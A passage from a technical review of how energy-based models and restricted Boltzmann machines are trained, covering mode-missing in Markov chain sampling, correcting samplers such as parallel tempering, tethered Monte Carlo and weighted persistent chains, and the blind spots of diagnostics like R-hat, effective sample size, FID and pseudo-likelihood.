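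The energy may still give the modes the wrong masses. Along a path that the first phase fits exactly, the energy falls by the squared distance between the noise image and its partner, which is not a log-probability. The second phase has to correct this. But if the chains from both starting points reach each mode in the data's proportions and do not cross between modes afterwards, the gradient for the modes' relative masses is close to zero whatever masses the energy gives them. Contrastive divergence had the same problem with the mixture of two Gaussians. Balcerak and colleagues also use the energy's curvature to estimate how many directions images vary in locally, but neither curvature nor FID would reveal an error in the relative masses.

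*Equilibrium Matching* (2025) also connects flow models with energies. It learns equilibrium dynamics and treats generation as optimisation. Dai and Du distinguish methods that fit a sampler's update by regression from methods that fit the likelihood of an energy. For the regression methods, good samples are again only indirect evidence about the density.

Contrastive training itself has also improved greatly. In *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) trained a transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A pretrained autoencoder first compressed each 256 × 256 image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. Training used 40 Langevin steps, starting from noise or a buffer, and a version of the extra loss from Du and colleagues. With 60 steps at generation, the largest model reached an FID of 3.82. A diffusion transformer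 of similar size scored 9.62 without guidance, a technique that strengthens the influence of the class label. However, the best guided model in the comparison reached 1.42.

When Lee and colleagues extended sampling towards 120 steps, the images became more recognisable but less diverse, and FID rose. They attribute this to samples concentrating in high-density modes. During longer runs, they stored only the state at step 40 in the buffer, so that the buffer stayed consistent with training.

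They saw the same tradeoff when they tripled the step size η and kept the noise σ fixed. For small steps, this sampler's stationary distribution is proportional to exp(−2ηE/σ²), so tripling η is roughly equivalent to dividing the temperature by three, which favours the deepest modes.

The model also avoids part of the problem because each chain receives a class label. The labels set the proportions of the 1,000 classes, so no chain has to move between classes. Chains still have to cover the different kinds of image within each class. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that short chains bias the gradient, especially when they fail to reach the model's low-energy regions. They suggest MCMC proposals that move between distinct modes as future work.

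### Why the evidence is weaker than for RBMs

For small RBMs, researchers can compute the partition function Z exactly and compare the model with a known distribution. Nobody can do this for an unrestricted network trained on photographs, so the probability mass of each mode is unknown. Long chains can reveal a spurious region, but they may miss others, and the share of time they spend in a region estimates its mass only if they move between regions many times.

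Image scores do not fill this gap. FID compares the means and covariances of image features without using the energy, and it responds weakly to small errors in the proportions of different kinds of images. If a share s of the samples moves from one kind of image to another, the mean features shift by s times the difference between the mean features of the two kinds. FID squares this shift, so an error of 1 percentage point adds only a hundredth as much to the mean term of the score as an error of 10 points.

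The FID score can also improve greatly for reasons unrelated to mixing. Lee and colleagues reduced it from 42.8 to 19.9 for a smaller model by training the model's internal features to match those of a pretrained vision network on real images. Instability does not necessarily indicate poor mixing either, since it can come from the architecture or the optimiser. Nijkamp and colleagues found that the Adam optimiser helped non-convergent training but interfered with learning a realistic long-run distribution.

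Tests on unfamiliar images do use the energy. Du and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 photograph had lower energy than an image from another source 82% of the time, averaged over four sources, compared with 57% for an earlier energy-based model. They suggest that better exploration during training had removed spurious modes. That is possible, but the test measures the energy only at images the researchers chose. A spurious mode of oversaturated images could hold most of the probability without affecting the result if none of the test images lie in it.

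## Experiments that replace the sampler during training

A model may train badly because the sampler misses modes, because it samples poorly within modes, or because of the optimiser. Changing only the sampler helps to separate these causes. If missed modes are the cause, a sampler that reaches them should correct the model, mainly by changing how much probability it assigns to each mode. A sampler that only moves faster within modes should improve the fit within each mode but leave those probabilities wrong.

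### Parallel tempering

Parallel tempering runs several chains at once, each at its own inverse temperature β between 0 and 1. The chain at β samples from a distribution proportional to exp(−βE(x)), so the chain at β = 1 samples from the model and the others sample from flattened versions of it. At β = 0.2, a barrier of height 15 has an effective height of 3, which reduces the exponential factor in the crossing time from about 3.3 million to 20. The algorithm occasionally proposes that two chains swap states, so that states from the flattened distributions can reach the chain at β = 1.

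Suppose the chains at β₁ and β₂ are in states x₁ and x₂. The probability of this pair is proportional to exp(−β₁E(x₁) − β₂E(x₂)), and after an exchange it is proportional to exp(−β₁E(x₂) − β₂E(x₁)). The Metropolis rule accepts the exchange with probability 1 or the ratio of the two, whichever is smaller:

exp((β₁ − β₂)(E(x₁) − E(x₂)))

The partition functions cancel in the acceptance probability for a swap between two chains. If the chain at β = 1 has energy −100 and a hotter chain has energy −90, the probability is e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.7% when the hotter chain is at β = 0.5, and e⁻¹ ≈ 37% when it is at β = 0.9. Typical energy differences grow with the number of units, so large models need many closely spaced temperatures.

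Desjardins and colleagues used tempered chains to train RBMs in 2010. According to Sekimoto and Yasuda (2026), in *Nonlocal Transition Kernel for Efficient Learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, this made training more stable than Gibbs sampling alone. Béreux, Decelle and colleagues (2024), in *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, credit tempering with important improvements on certain data sets, but note that it has to simulate every temperature while the gradient uses samples from only one. With ten temperatures, a fair comparison would give the ordinary chains ten times as many steps. More stable training is also weak evidence that the chains missed fewer modes, because heating speeds up movement within modes too.

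### Narrow modes that vanish on heating

Woodard and colleagues prove that parallel tempering mixes rapidly if four conditions hold as the problem grows.

- Each chain mixes rapidly within each mode.
- The hottest chain moves rapidly between modes.
- The distributions at neighbouring temperatures overlap enough for exchanges to succeed.
- No mode loses more than a polynomial factor of its probability on heating.

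The theorem distinguishes polynomial from exponential growth, but it is too loose to show how long to run the chains. For two modes and ten temperatures, the spectral gap it guarantees is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁹, even if every other factor in the bound is ideal. *Improved Bound for Mixing Time of Parallel Tempering* (2023) still describes the theoretical guarantees as limited, although the method is highly effective in practice. For simulated tempering, in which a single chain changes temperature, *Polynomial Mixing Times of Simulated Tempering for Mixture Targets by Conductance Decomposition* (2025) proves polynomial bounds on mixing time that include the effect of the separation between components.

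The fourth condition fails when modes of similar mass have very different widths. In the earlier example of a single deep state and a million shallower ones, the deep state has 14% of the probability at β = 1. At β = 0.5 its weight is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, while the others have a total weight of 10⁶ · e⁴ ≈ 5.5 × 10⁷, so its share falls to 0.04%. For well-separated Gaussian modes of equal mass in d dimensions, heating changes the ratio of their masses from 1 to

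(σ₁/σ₂)^(d(1−β))

where σ₁ and σ₂ are their widths. If one mode is half as wide as the other in each of 100 dimensions, it has about a thousandth of the other's mass at β = 0.9 and about 10⁻¹⁵ of it at β = 0.5. Hot chains can cross the barrier easily but almost never find the narrow mode. Cold chains would stay in the narrow mode if they reached it, but they cannot cross the barrier.

Woodard, Schmidler and Huber (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Torpid Mixing of Parallel and Simulated Tempering*, turn this argument into a theorem. They define the persistence γ(A, β) of a set A as its probability at β divided by its probability at β = 1, or 1 if that ratio is larger. Let Φ(A, β) be the conductance of A at β divided by the probability outside A. Whatever temperatures one chooses, the spectral gap of parallel tempering is at most

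12 · max over β of γ(A, β) · Φ(A, β)

For a narrow mode, the conductance is tiny at low temperatures and the persistence is tiny at high ones, so their product can be small at every temperature. Even a mode that loses mass only at intermediate temperatures can be hard to reach, because exchanges between distant temperatures rarely succeed. The run can still appear to work, since neighbouring chains can exchange states often and the hottest chain can mix well. This limit matters for trained RBMs because their valleys differ substantially in width.

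### Tempering along the training run

Clustered data make tempering difficult in a related way. Béreux and colleagues explain that the modes of models trained on such data can disappear abruptly at a certain temperature, as in a first-order phase transition such as melting. Exchanges across that temperature rarely succeed unless the temperature ladder has many intermediate steps. During training, by contrast, the modes separate gradually as the weights grow.

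Their alternative, parallel trajectory tempering, therefore replaces the heated models with copies saved at earlier stages of training. For neighbouring copies with energies E_t and E_{t−1}, the same derivation as before gives an acceptance ratio of

exp(ΔE(x_t) − ΔE(x_{t−1})), where ΔE(x) = E_t(x) − E_{t−1}(x)

The earliest copy of the model is easy to sample, and the exchanges carry its states to the final model. Béreux and colleagues save copies at intervals chosen so that about 25% of exchanges are accepted. Varying this rate between 20% and 50% did not affect the total computation needed for the chains to converge.

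Béreux and colleagues tested trajectory tempering on RBMs trained on handwritten 0s and 1s, human genetic data and configurations of an Ising model. Ordinary Gibbs chains rarely moved between clusters in 10,000 steps, and the researchers estimate that proper sampling would need one to ten million. They counted crossings between clusters in 1,000 chains, and included the Gibbs steps from all parallel models in each method's total. Trajectory tempering produced the most crossings on all three data sets, ahead of ordinary parallel tempering and a method that trains extra RBMs to help with sampling. Because the RBMs were already trained, the comparison measures movement between modes but not its effect on learning.

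For training, the same paper instead starts from an RBM whose weights contain only the data's first few principal components. The probability of a visible state then depends on only a few projections, so one can tabulate it on a grid, fit it by convex optimisation and draw independent samples from it. Memory limits the grid to about four dimensions. Training then continues with ordinary PCD-100. Both this version and PCD-100 from scratch used a learning rate of 0.01 and the same number of samples.

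On clustered data, the pre-trained RBMs balanced the modes much better and reached a higher test log-likelihood with a very similar amount of computation. Pre-training was not particularly useful on photographs of faces or the full set of ten digits, which are not strongly clustered. This pattern would be expected if pre-training helps by balancing separate modes. However, pre-training changes the initial weights as well as the chains' starting distribution. Its advantage may also shrink in long runs, when the persistent chains fall out of equilibrium again.

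### Phase coexistence and sampling along a chosen direction

In *Learning a Restricted Boltzmann Machine using biased Monte Carlo sampling*, Béreux, Decelle and colleagues (2022) replace the usual sampler with tethered Monte Carlo. They compare a model of clustered data to a substance in which two phases coexist, such as ice and water at the melting point. Each cluster is a stable phase, and the states between clusters have almost no probability. Tethered Monte Carlo forces chains to visit these intermediate states.

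Let m(v) be the projection of a visible state onto the data's first principal component, rescaled so that the data lie between 0 and 1. For a target value m̂, the constrained chain samples from a distribution proportional to

exp(−E(v, h) − (α/2)(m(v) − m̂)²)

With α = 10,000, the penalty holds m(v) to within roughly 0.01 of the target. The method then takes four steps.

1. Choose a grid of targets that covers the range of the data and a margin on each side.
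2. Run separate chains at each target and record the average of m(v) − m̂, which measures how strongly the model pulls the state away from the target.
3. Let W(m̂) be the sum of the expression above over all states. The derivative of ln W(m̂) is α⟨m(v) − m̂⟩, so integrating the measured averages gives W up to a constant, and normalising W gives the probability p(m̂).
4. Compute the negative phase as ∫ ⟨f⟩_m̂ p(m̂) dm̂, where ⟨f⟩_m̂ is the average of f at target m̂.

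Tethered sampling calculates the relative mass of two modes by adding up the pulls along the path between them, so no chain has to cross the barrier. On an RBM that correctly modelled five clusters in 1,000 dimensions, ordinary Gibbs chains were still trapped in one cluster after 100,000 sweeps. Thirty sweeps of tethered sampling at 250 targets produced all five clusters in the right proportions.

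Béreux and colleagues then used the method to train an RBM on two clusters, also in 1,000 dimensions, and compared it with a run that used ordinary sampling. Both runs used persistent chains and ten sweeps per update. The tethered run learned two equally probable modes in the right places. In the ordinary run, chains crossed between the clusters freely until about the 91st update, but only rarely by the 96th. After that, the fraction of chains in each cluster stayed fixed while the model came to give one cluster almost all of the probability. This drift matches the one calculated earlier for two Gaussians.

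The ordinary run was very unstable, so it used a learning rate of 0.0001, a hundredth of the rate in the tethered run. The lower rate should have helped the persistent chains keep up with the model, so it is unlikely to explain their failure. The leading singular value of the weights kept growing in the ordinary run but levelled off in the tethered one. The modes in the ordinary run also moved to the wrong positions. Errors in the modes' proportions can therefore distort their shapes and locations, so better samples within a mode do not always mean that the sampler explores that mode better.

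On handwritten 0s and 1s, both runs used a learning rate of 0.01 and ten sweeps per update, so the comparison is closer. Early in training, when the model had learned only the direction that separates the two digits, the autocorrelation time exceeded 10 million sweeps with ordinary sampling but stayed below 15 with the constraint. Ordinary chains mixed faster after about 100 updates, once the model had learned other directions that gave them a way around the barrier.

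After 1,001 updates, Béreux and colleagues drew samples from both models with 10 million ordinary sweeps. The digits were about equally well formed, but the tethered model better reproduced the ratio of 1s to 0s and the variety of their shapes. Ordinary Gibbs chains also moved between digits faster in the tethered model. Training with the better sampler had therefore changed the learned energy function.

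They obtained similar results on the human genetic data by constraining two directions at once, but the amount of computation rises steeply with the number of directions. A grid of 250 targets in one direction becomes 62,500 in two and about 16 million in three. The constraint also links all the visible units, so a graphics card can no longer update them in parallel. The directions must separate all the important modes, because a spurious mode with the same projection as the data can still trap the constrained chains if it differs in some other direction.

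### Jumps suggested by the data

Hinton, Welling and Mnih's *Wormholes Improve Contrastive Divergence* adds long jumps to short chains and leaves the rest of the training method unchanged. The simplest version picks two training points at random, adds the difference between them to the chain's current state, and accepts or rejects the result by the Metropolis rule. A difference and its opposite are equally likely, so the jumps satisfy detailed balance.

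The acceptance rule also accounts for the widths of the modes. A jump from a deep, narrow mode is likely to land in a wide, shallow one, but the chain usually rejects it because the energy rises. A jump in the other direction usually misses the narrow mode, but the chain accepts it if it lands there. When the two modes have equal mass, the chain jumps between them equally often in each direction.

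In one experiment, a small neural network learned an energy function from 1,024 points in four well-separated clusters in the plane. After 1,000 updates of contrastive divergence, some modes had much too little probability. Hinton and colleagues then added jumps between modes and continued training, and after ten updates the probability of each mode matched the data. The network, data and local sampler stayed the same, so this is unusually direct evidence that a lack of movement between modes had caused the error.

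The simple jumps work poorly in many dimensions, because modes usually have different shapes and most jumps land at high energy. Hinton and colleagues therefore tried two refinements. One follows each jump with 20 steps of descent to a nearby low-energy region, fits a Gaussian there and samples from it. The other fits a mixture of Gaussians to the data in advance and surrounds each component with an ellipsoid. A chain inside one ellipsoid can jump to the corresponding point in another. The algorithm chooses the destination ellipsoid with probability proportional to its volume.

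They compared the three versions on models of two narrow, perpendicular ridges, with extra low-variance dimensions. Each of the 1,024 chains proposed one jump per iteration.

| Dimensions | Simple jumps that changed mode | With local descent | Between fitted regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 372 |
| 8 | 3 | 19 | 397 |
| 32 | 1 | 9 | 295 |
| Relative run time | 1 | 2.6 | 1 |

Jumps between fitted regions succeeded about 29% of the time even in 32 dimensions, and they took no longer to run than simple jumps. In two dimensions, where Hinton and colleagues also resumed training, these jumps corrected an imbalance between the ridges much faster than simple jumps did.

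The method relies on the data to locate the modes. The fitted regions contain no jump targets in spurious modes, so the jumps do not help chains find those modes. The method also fails when the data have exponentially many modes, for example when many independent features can each take one of two values.

### A round trip through a stack of models

Sekimoto and Yasuda's method, published in August 2026, doesn't need fitted regions. It builds on deep tempering, which stacks extra RBMs above the one being trained. Each extra RBM learns the distribution of the hidden states of the RBM below it. Its visible layer is the same size as that RBM's hidden layer, so the two layers can swap states. The upper RBMs are smaller and should mix faster, but a state moves by at most one level per step.

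The new method makes a round trip in a single step. It draws a hidden state, proposes an exchange with the next RBM, and continues up to the top RBM. It runs one Gibbs step there, then proposes the same exchanges in reverse order on the way down. Each exchange has its own acceptance test, so one rejection does not cancel the whole trip.

Sekimoto and Yasuda first reproduced the failure in an RBM with 10 visible and 100 hidden units, small enough to compute the log-likelihood and the error in the negative phase exactly. With one Gibbs step per update, the log-likelihood eventually fell as the error grew and the chain's second-largest eigenvalue approached 1. Adding RBMs to the stack gradually reduced this decline. With three, the new method appeared to train stably and outperformed deep tempering. On five clustered data sets with 20 to 65 binary variables, its log-likelihood was similar to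 or better than that of the other two methods.

Each sampler made one transition per update, but the transitions take different amounts of computation. With the layer sizes in the small experiment, a round trip redraws 372 units, compared with 110 for a Gibbs step, and the extra RBMs also need training. A control with three or four Gibbs steps per update would show how much of the gain comes from the extra computation. The comparison with deep tempering is fairer, since a deep tempering step redraws at least as many units as a round trip.

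The small experiment is also ambiguous evidence about missed modes. Its 100 training examples came from an RBM with weak random weights. The largest singular value of that RBM's weight matrix should be about 1.3, well below the threshold of 4 at which modes usually separate, so the modes that slowed the chains were probably small groups of training examples rather than clusters in the underlying distribution.

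### Persistent chains with weights

Carbone and colleagues leave the chains where they are and correct the proportions by weighting them. Suppose a set of chains represents the model correctly before a parameter update. The update changes the energy of a state x from E_old(x) to E_new(x), so the chain at x should now count exp(E_old(x) − E_new(x)) times as much. Each chain therefore carries a log-weight A, initially 0, and

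A ← A + E_old(x) − E_new(x)

The chain then takes an MCMC step under the new energy. The negative phase is the weighted average Σ f(x)e^A / Σ e^A, and the average of e^A estimates the ratio of the current Z to the initial one. Physicists call this relation the Jarzynski equality.

Langevin steps without an acceptance test introduce a further error, which the full algorithm also corrects. If a chain moves from x to y, the update is

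A ← A + a_old(x, y) − a_new(y, x)

a(x, y) = E(x) + ½(y − x)·∇E(x) + (ε²/8)‖∇E(x)‖²

The additional terms compare the probability of the step from x to y with that of the reverse step.

In the mixture of two Gaussians, half of the chains stay in each mode while z rises from 0 to the correct value of 0.85. The weights in the second mode are multiplied by e^(−0.85) ≈ 0.43, so its weighted share is 0.43/1.43 = 30%. This matches the data, and the drift stops even though no chain has crossed between modes. The algorithm also learned the correct mixture weight in the 50-dimensional version.

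Carbone and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on 5,600 images of the digit 2, 2,800 of the digit 3 and 1,400 of the digit 6. They used 1,024 chains and measured the proportions of generated digits with a classifier. Both weighted and unweighted persistent chains produced all three digits with reasonable image quality, but only the weighted version accurately recovered the 4:2:1 proportions. The similar image quality suggests that the two versions differ mostly in these proportions rather than in how well they sample each digit.

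On CIFAR-10, the evidence is less specific.

| Training method | FID |
|---|---|
| Persistent chains | 38.25 |
| Persistent chains with random image changes | 36.43 |
| Weighted chains, multinomial resampling | 32.18 |
| Weighted chains, systematic resampling | 30.24 |

Training took about 36 hours with weights and 34 without. The lower FID could reflect better proportions, but the weights also correct the error of finite Langevin steps, and resampling removes chains in improbable states.

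### Degenerate weights and empty modes

The weights become less useful as they spread out. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size. As a fraction of the number of chains, it equals the square of the mean weight e^A divided by the mean of the squared weights. If the log-weights have a normal distribution with standard deviation s, this fraction is about exp(−s²). It is 37% for s = 1 and about 0.01% for s = 3, at which point a single chain can dominate an average over 1,024. If each update changes the log-weights by independent amounts with a standard deviation of only 0.03, s reaches 3 after 10,000 updates.

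Resampling counteracts the spread of the weights. When the effective sample size falls below a threshold, the algorithm draws new chains from the old ones, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and resets every A to 0. Chains with large weights are copied several times, while those with small weights tend to disappear. In the example with two Gaussians, this turns a 50–50 split of the chains into a 70–30 split, again without any crossings. Multinomial resampling draws each new chain independently. Systematic resampling adds less noise because it spaces the draws evenly.

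Copies made by resampling start at the same state and take time to become independent. Resampling can also leave a small mode with no samples by chance. Carbone and colleagues avoid resampling early in training for this reason, and one resampling step was enough in their paper's digit experiment.

If training creates a mode that no chain has entered, reweighting cannot recover it, because reweighting only changes the proportions among the modes the chains already cover. The equality still holds as an average over infinitely many chains, but that average includes very rare chains that entered the new mode and acquired enormous weights. A set of a thousand chains will usually contain none of them, so its estimates of the gradient and Z omit the mode. Weighting therefore corrects misallocation, but it prevents support loss only if each mode contains some chains when the barriers form.

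Béreux and colleagues (2024) had much less success when they applied the method to RBMs. Training eventually became very unstable on most of their data sets. They attribute this to frequent resampling, which leaves too few independent chains around the transitions where new modes form. More Gibbs steps or a lower learning rate can reduce the problem, but they made training too slow.

### Score matching and the limits of removing the sampler

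If bad samples were the only cause of wrong proportions, a method that needs no samples should get the proportions right. Score matching is such a method. It fits the slope of the model's log-density to that of the data's by minimising

F = ½ ⟨‖∇ ln p_data(x) − ∇ ln p(x)‖²⟩_data

Z does not depend on x, so it drops out of the slope of the model's log density. A rearrangement also removes the unknown slope of log p_data. But Carbone and colleagues point out that such methods provably cannot learn the relative weights of modes separated by low-density regions.

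The signal is weak for the mixture of two Gaussians with centres 10 apart. Suppose 30% of the data lie in the second mode and the model assigns it 50%. The average log-likelihood is 0.08 nats below its maximum, but F is about 10⁻⁶. The slopes differ noticeably only near the midpoint between the modes, and 100,000 data points usually include none within half a unit of it. With centres 20 apart, the loss in log-likelihood is the same, but F falls to about 10⁻²².

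The training objective can produce wrong proportions even without Markov chains, so wrong proportions in a trained model do not prove that its chains missed modes.

### Mode coverage or better sampling in general

The proportions of known modes are better evidence than likelihoods or image scores, which can improve for many reasons. The data-suggested jumps, the tethered runs and the weighted chains all corrected these proportions, although they work in very different ways. Weighting is especially informative because it doesn't help chains move, so its success with the digits is hard to explain by faster mixing within modes. Part of that success may still come from the correction for finite step size.

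The evidence from tempering and from stacked RBMs is weaker, because these methods also improve sampling within modes and use more computation per update. A stronger test would give the ordinary chains the same computing time and add a sampler that speeds up movement within each mode while preventing any movement between modes. If that sampler improved the model as much as an unrestricted one, missed modes could not be the main cause of the ordinary chains' worse results.

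These experiments also provide much more evidence about modes that match data than about spurious ones. The clusters were known in advance, and the chains usually occupied all of them before the barriers grew, so the errors that the new samplers corrected were mostly misallocation. The closest test of adding previously unvisited modes used minima from the quantum annealer. It brought no improvement, but it did not weight the minima by their mass. The samplers that do weight modes by mass have not been compared on a model with a known spurious mode, where one could measure how fast training removes it.

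## Diagnostics computed from the chains alone

In the sampler-replacement experiments, the researchers knew the data's clusters in advance. Practitioners don't know them in most training runs, so they judge the sampler by its output. Statisticians designed the standard checks for a fixed target distribution. Each check summarises one number per state, such as the value of a variable or the energy.

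### Trace plots and effective sample size

A trace plot shows such a number against the step count. A chain that has not settled drifts, and a chain that rejects most proposals produces flat stretches, which *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) treats as a sign of slow mixing. A chain stuck in one mode may show neither sign and instead fluctuate around a constant level, exactly as it would if that mode were the whole distribution. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, show two chains that each look stable but sit at different levels, which is obvious only when one plots them together.

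The effective sample size (ESS) of a chain is the number of independent draws that would estimate an average with the same variance as the chain does. For N draws it is N/τ_int, where τ_int is the integrated autocorrelation time, so 10,000 draws with τ_int = 20 have an ESS of 500. The usual autocorrelation estimate uses deviations from the chain's own average, so for a chain trapped in one mode it reflects only movement within that mode. Margossian and Gelman (2023), in *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, note that ESS is a property of stationary chains and does not account for bias.

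The bias can be far larger than the error that the ESS implies. In the earlier numerical example, the trapped chains estimated an average of 0.2 instead of 0.48. If the quantity is 0 or 1 and the ESS is 5,000, the standard error is about 0.006, but the actual error is 0.28, roughly 50 times as large. Running the chains for longer shrinks the standard error and leaves the actual error unchanged. (The ESS that one computes from importance weights is a different quantity with a similar weakness: Xu found values near the maximum for a sampler that missed 87% of the mass.)

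### R-hat and its variants

R-hat, written R̂, compares several chains with one another. After discarding a warm-up period, let W be the average variance within a chain and B the variance of the chains' averages. In the form that Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *Nested R̂*, use,

R̂ = √((W + B)/W) = √(1 + B/W)

If all chains sample the same distribution for long enough, B shrinks towards 0 and R̂ approaches 1. At equilibrium, W/B estimates the ESS of a single chain. The threshold of 1.01 that Vehtari and colleagues recommend therefore corresponds to about 50 independent draws per chain, and the older threshold of 1.1 to about five. In an example from *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, R̂ fell below 1.1 within 100 steps, but one chain's estimate of 1.11 still had a standard error of 0.11 at that point.

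Several variants correct weaknesses of the basic formula.

- Split R-hat cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so a steady drift raises B.
- Rank-normalised R-hat replaces each value by its rank among all the draws and converts the ranks to a normal distribution. Without this step, R̂ can be close to 1 for a quantity with infinite variance even if one chain is in the wrong place.
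- Folded R-hat uses each value's distance from the overall median, which reveals chains that have the same average but different spreads.

Vehtari and colleagues compute rank-normalised and folded R-hat from split chains and report the larger value. In one test, they gave one of four chains a third of the variance of the others. Ordinary split R-hat stayed well below 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions, while their version detected the problem. Folding also helps with some modes that share a centre. In the earlier example of two Gaussians with variances 1 and 2, each coordinate averages zero in both shells, but its average distance from zero is 41% greater in the outer one.

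Energy-based models usually train with hundreds of short chains, for which ordinary R̂ is too strict a convergence test. Margossian and colleagues split the variance of a chain's average into two parts. One part comes from the starting state and vanishes once the chain no longer depends on it. The other comes from chance during the run and shrinks only with more draws. Because of this second part, R̂ stays at about 1.05 or more when each chain has an effective sample size of 10, however long the warm-up.

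Nested R-hat runs several groups of chains, starting all the chains in a group from the same state, and compares the groups' averages. Averaging over m chains divides the variance due to chance by m but does not reduce the variance due to the starting states. With a single draw from each chain, the value at convergence is √(1 + 1/m), or about 1.004 for groups of 128. On a mixture of two well-separated Gaussians in 100 dimensions, nested R-hat stayed large, correctly indicating that the chains had not converged.

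### When every chain is in the same mode

All these versions measure disagreement between chains, so they fail when all the chains miss the same mode. Smola (2026), in *MCMC Can See Can't See*, started four chains in the same half of a distribution with two equal, well-separated Gaussian modes. Each chain ran for 20,000 Langevin steps with an acceptance test, and none reached the other mode. Over 30 repetitions, the largest R̂ was 1.0023 and the smallest ESS was 4,858, so every run passed the usual checks while missing half of the probability.

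Smola explains the failure with an identity. The chains' average squared error equals the square of their shared error plus the variance between chains, and R-hat responds only to the variance.

Smola chose the starting points to produce this failure. With random starts, how often it happens depends on the size of the missed mode's basin of attraction. If each start has probability b of landing in that basin and no chain crosses a barrier, n independent chains all miss the mode with probability (1 − b)ⁿ.

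| Independent starts | All miss a mode with b = 5% | All miss a mode with b = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 99.6% |
| 16 | 44% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Less than 10⁻²² | 37% |

This calculation does not include the mode's mass, which can differ greatly from the size of its basin, as the earlier example of a deep state and a wide mode shows. Adding chains therefore protects well against missing modes with large basins, but these may not be the modes that matter most for the gradient.

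For nested R-hat, n is the number of different starting states. Margossian and colleagues ran 2,048 chains in 16 groups in their main experiments. With b = 5%, all 16 groups would start outside the mode 44% of the time, whereas at least one of 2,048 separate starts would almost certainly be inside it. They acknowledge this risk and recommend between 8 and 256 starting states for 2,048 chains.

Even if one chain reaches the mode, R̂ may not change much. Suppose 1 of 100 chains is in a second mode, and the mean of the monitored quantity differs by D between the two modes. Then B = D²/100, and R̂ exceeds 1.01 only if D is more than about 1.4 times the standard deviation within a mode. Two kinds of image can differ by less than that in every pixel.

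Monitoring more quantities cannot guarantee convergence. Smola proves that for any finite list of monitored averages, some chain that has not converged matches the target on all of them at every finite time. The proof moves probability between m + 2 regions, where m is the number of monitored averages. Keeping those averages and the total probability fixed imposes m + 1 linear conditions on the m + 2 changes in probability, so some non-zero set of changes always satisfies them. For example, if the only monitored quantity equals 0, 1 and 2 in three equally probable modes, chains divided 25%, 50% and 25% between them still give the correct average of 1.

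The theorem assumes that the user knows the exact averages under the target. Without them, diagnostics can only compare the chains with each other. In training, a missed mode would not harm the current gradient if the chains still gave the correct average of −∂E/∂θ for every parameter, but the chains are run because those averages are unknown.

Margossian and Gelman point out that fear of a hidden mode can justify running a sampler forever. They recommend several diagnostics, since none is completely reliable alone.

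### When chains are in different modes

Chains that start in different modes and stay there produce a high R̂, but this does not show whether the share of pooled samples in each mode is wrong. In *The MCMC convergence graph*, Gu, Lakatos and Hamis (2026) ran eight chains on two equally probable Gaussian modes in the plane, centred at −0.5 and 0.5 on the horizontal axis, with a variance of 0.008. Five chains stayed in one mode and three in the other. R̂ was 5.69 for the horizontal coordinate and 1.000 for the vertical coordinate, where the modes coincide.

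The formula reproduces the first value. Splitting the chains gives ten halves in one mode and six in the other, so B is about 0.25 and R̂ ≈ √(1 + 0.25/0.008) ≈ 5.68. The calculation doesn't use the modes' true masses, so R̂ would be the same if they held 90% and 10% of the probability. The second value shows how much R̂ depends on the quantity used to compute it. In a model where x and −x have the same energy, an R̂ computed from the energy would stay near 1 even if the chains were divided between opposite modes.

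R̂ can be high even when the negative phase is good, because chains that never cross between modes can still give an accurate average if the right share of them starts in each mode.

The multi-chain ESS of Vehtari and colleagues also falls when the chains' distributions differ, because it measures autocorrelation relative to the variance of the pooled draws. When chains are stuck in different modes, this ESS is close to the number of modes found. If four chains with 1,000 independent draws each were divided between two distant modes, the multi-chain ESS would be about 2, whereas the single-chain values would add up to 4,000.

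Gu and colleagues use R̂ to group the chains. They compute it for every pair of chains, connect the pairs with a value below 1.05, and treat each connected group as one explored region. This distinguishes chains that mix well in separate modes from chains that fail to mix at all. A mode needs at least two chains to form a group. With 20 chains and ten equally likely modes, an average of 2.7 chains would be alone in their mode. The method cannot find modes that no chain visited. Gu and colleagues also warn that the share of chains in a group is not an estimate of the mode's mass.

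The fraction of chains that end up in a mode can be very different from that mode's share of the probability mass. Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, drew 30 data points from a mixture with two-thirds of its weight at 5 and one-third at −5, then sampled the two unknown centres with the weights fixed. Swapping the centres creates a second, wrong mode, and four of the eight chains got stuck there. If 20 points lie near 5 and 10 near −5, the correct mode has about 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000 times the mass of the wrong one, but pooling the chains gives each mode half of the samples. Yao and colleagues instead weight the chains by how well they predict held-out data, though they acknowledge that this does not generally recover the true masses.

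### Signals commonly watched during training

Reconstruction error is the change in an image over one Gibbs step. Decelle and colleagues write that this test and several others establish at most that the data are stable for a few steps. The error depends only on transitions that start at the data, so a spurious mode elsewhere has no effect on it.

Reconstruction error can even fall because of a change that makes sampling worse. A pixel whose input favours its current value by 2 changes in about 12% of steps. If training triples all the weights and biases, the same hidden state gives an input of 6, and the pixel changes in about 0.25% of steps. The reconstruction error falls almost fiftyfold, but every energy barrier triples.

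Pseudo-likelihood replaces the probability of a whole image with the product of each pixel's probability given all the other pixels. Let F(v) be the energy of a visible state after summing over the hidden units, and let v⁽ʲ⁾ be the same image with pixel j switched. The log-pseudo-likelihood is

Σⱼ ln σ(F(v⁽ʲ⁾) − F(v))

The pseudo-likelihood is easy to compute exactly because the partition function Z cancels. But it depends only on the energies of the data images and of images that differ from them by one pixel. For 10,000 binary images of 784 pixels, that is at most 7.85 million of about 10²³⁶ possible states. A spurious mode outside this set can hold most of the model's probability without changing the pseudo-likelihood.

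Pseudo-likelihood also does not reveal wrong proportions between distant modes. Raising the energy of an entire mode by 8 multiplies its unnormalised mass by about 0.0003. For an image well inside the mode, F(v) and every F(v⁽ʲ⁾) rise by the same amount, so the differences that determine the pseudo-likelihood stay the same. Training can therefore improve individual pixel predictions while the model loses a mode that contains data.

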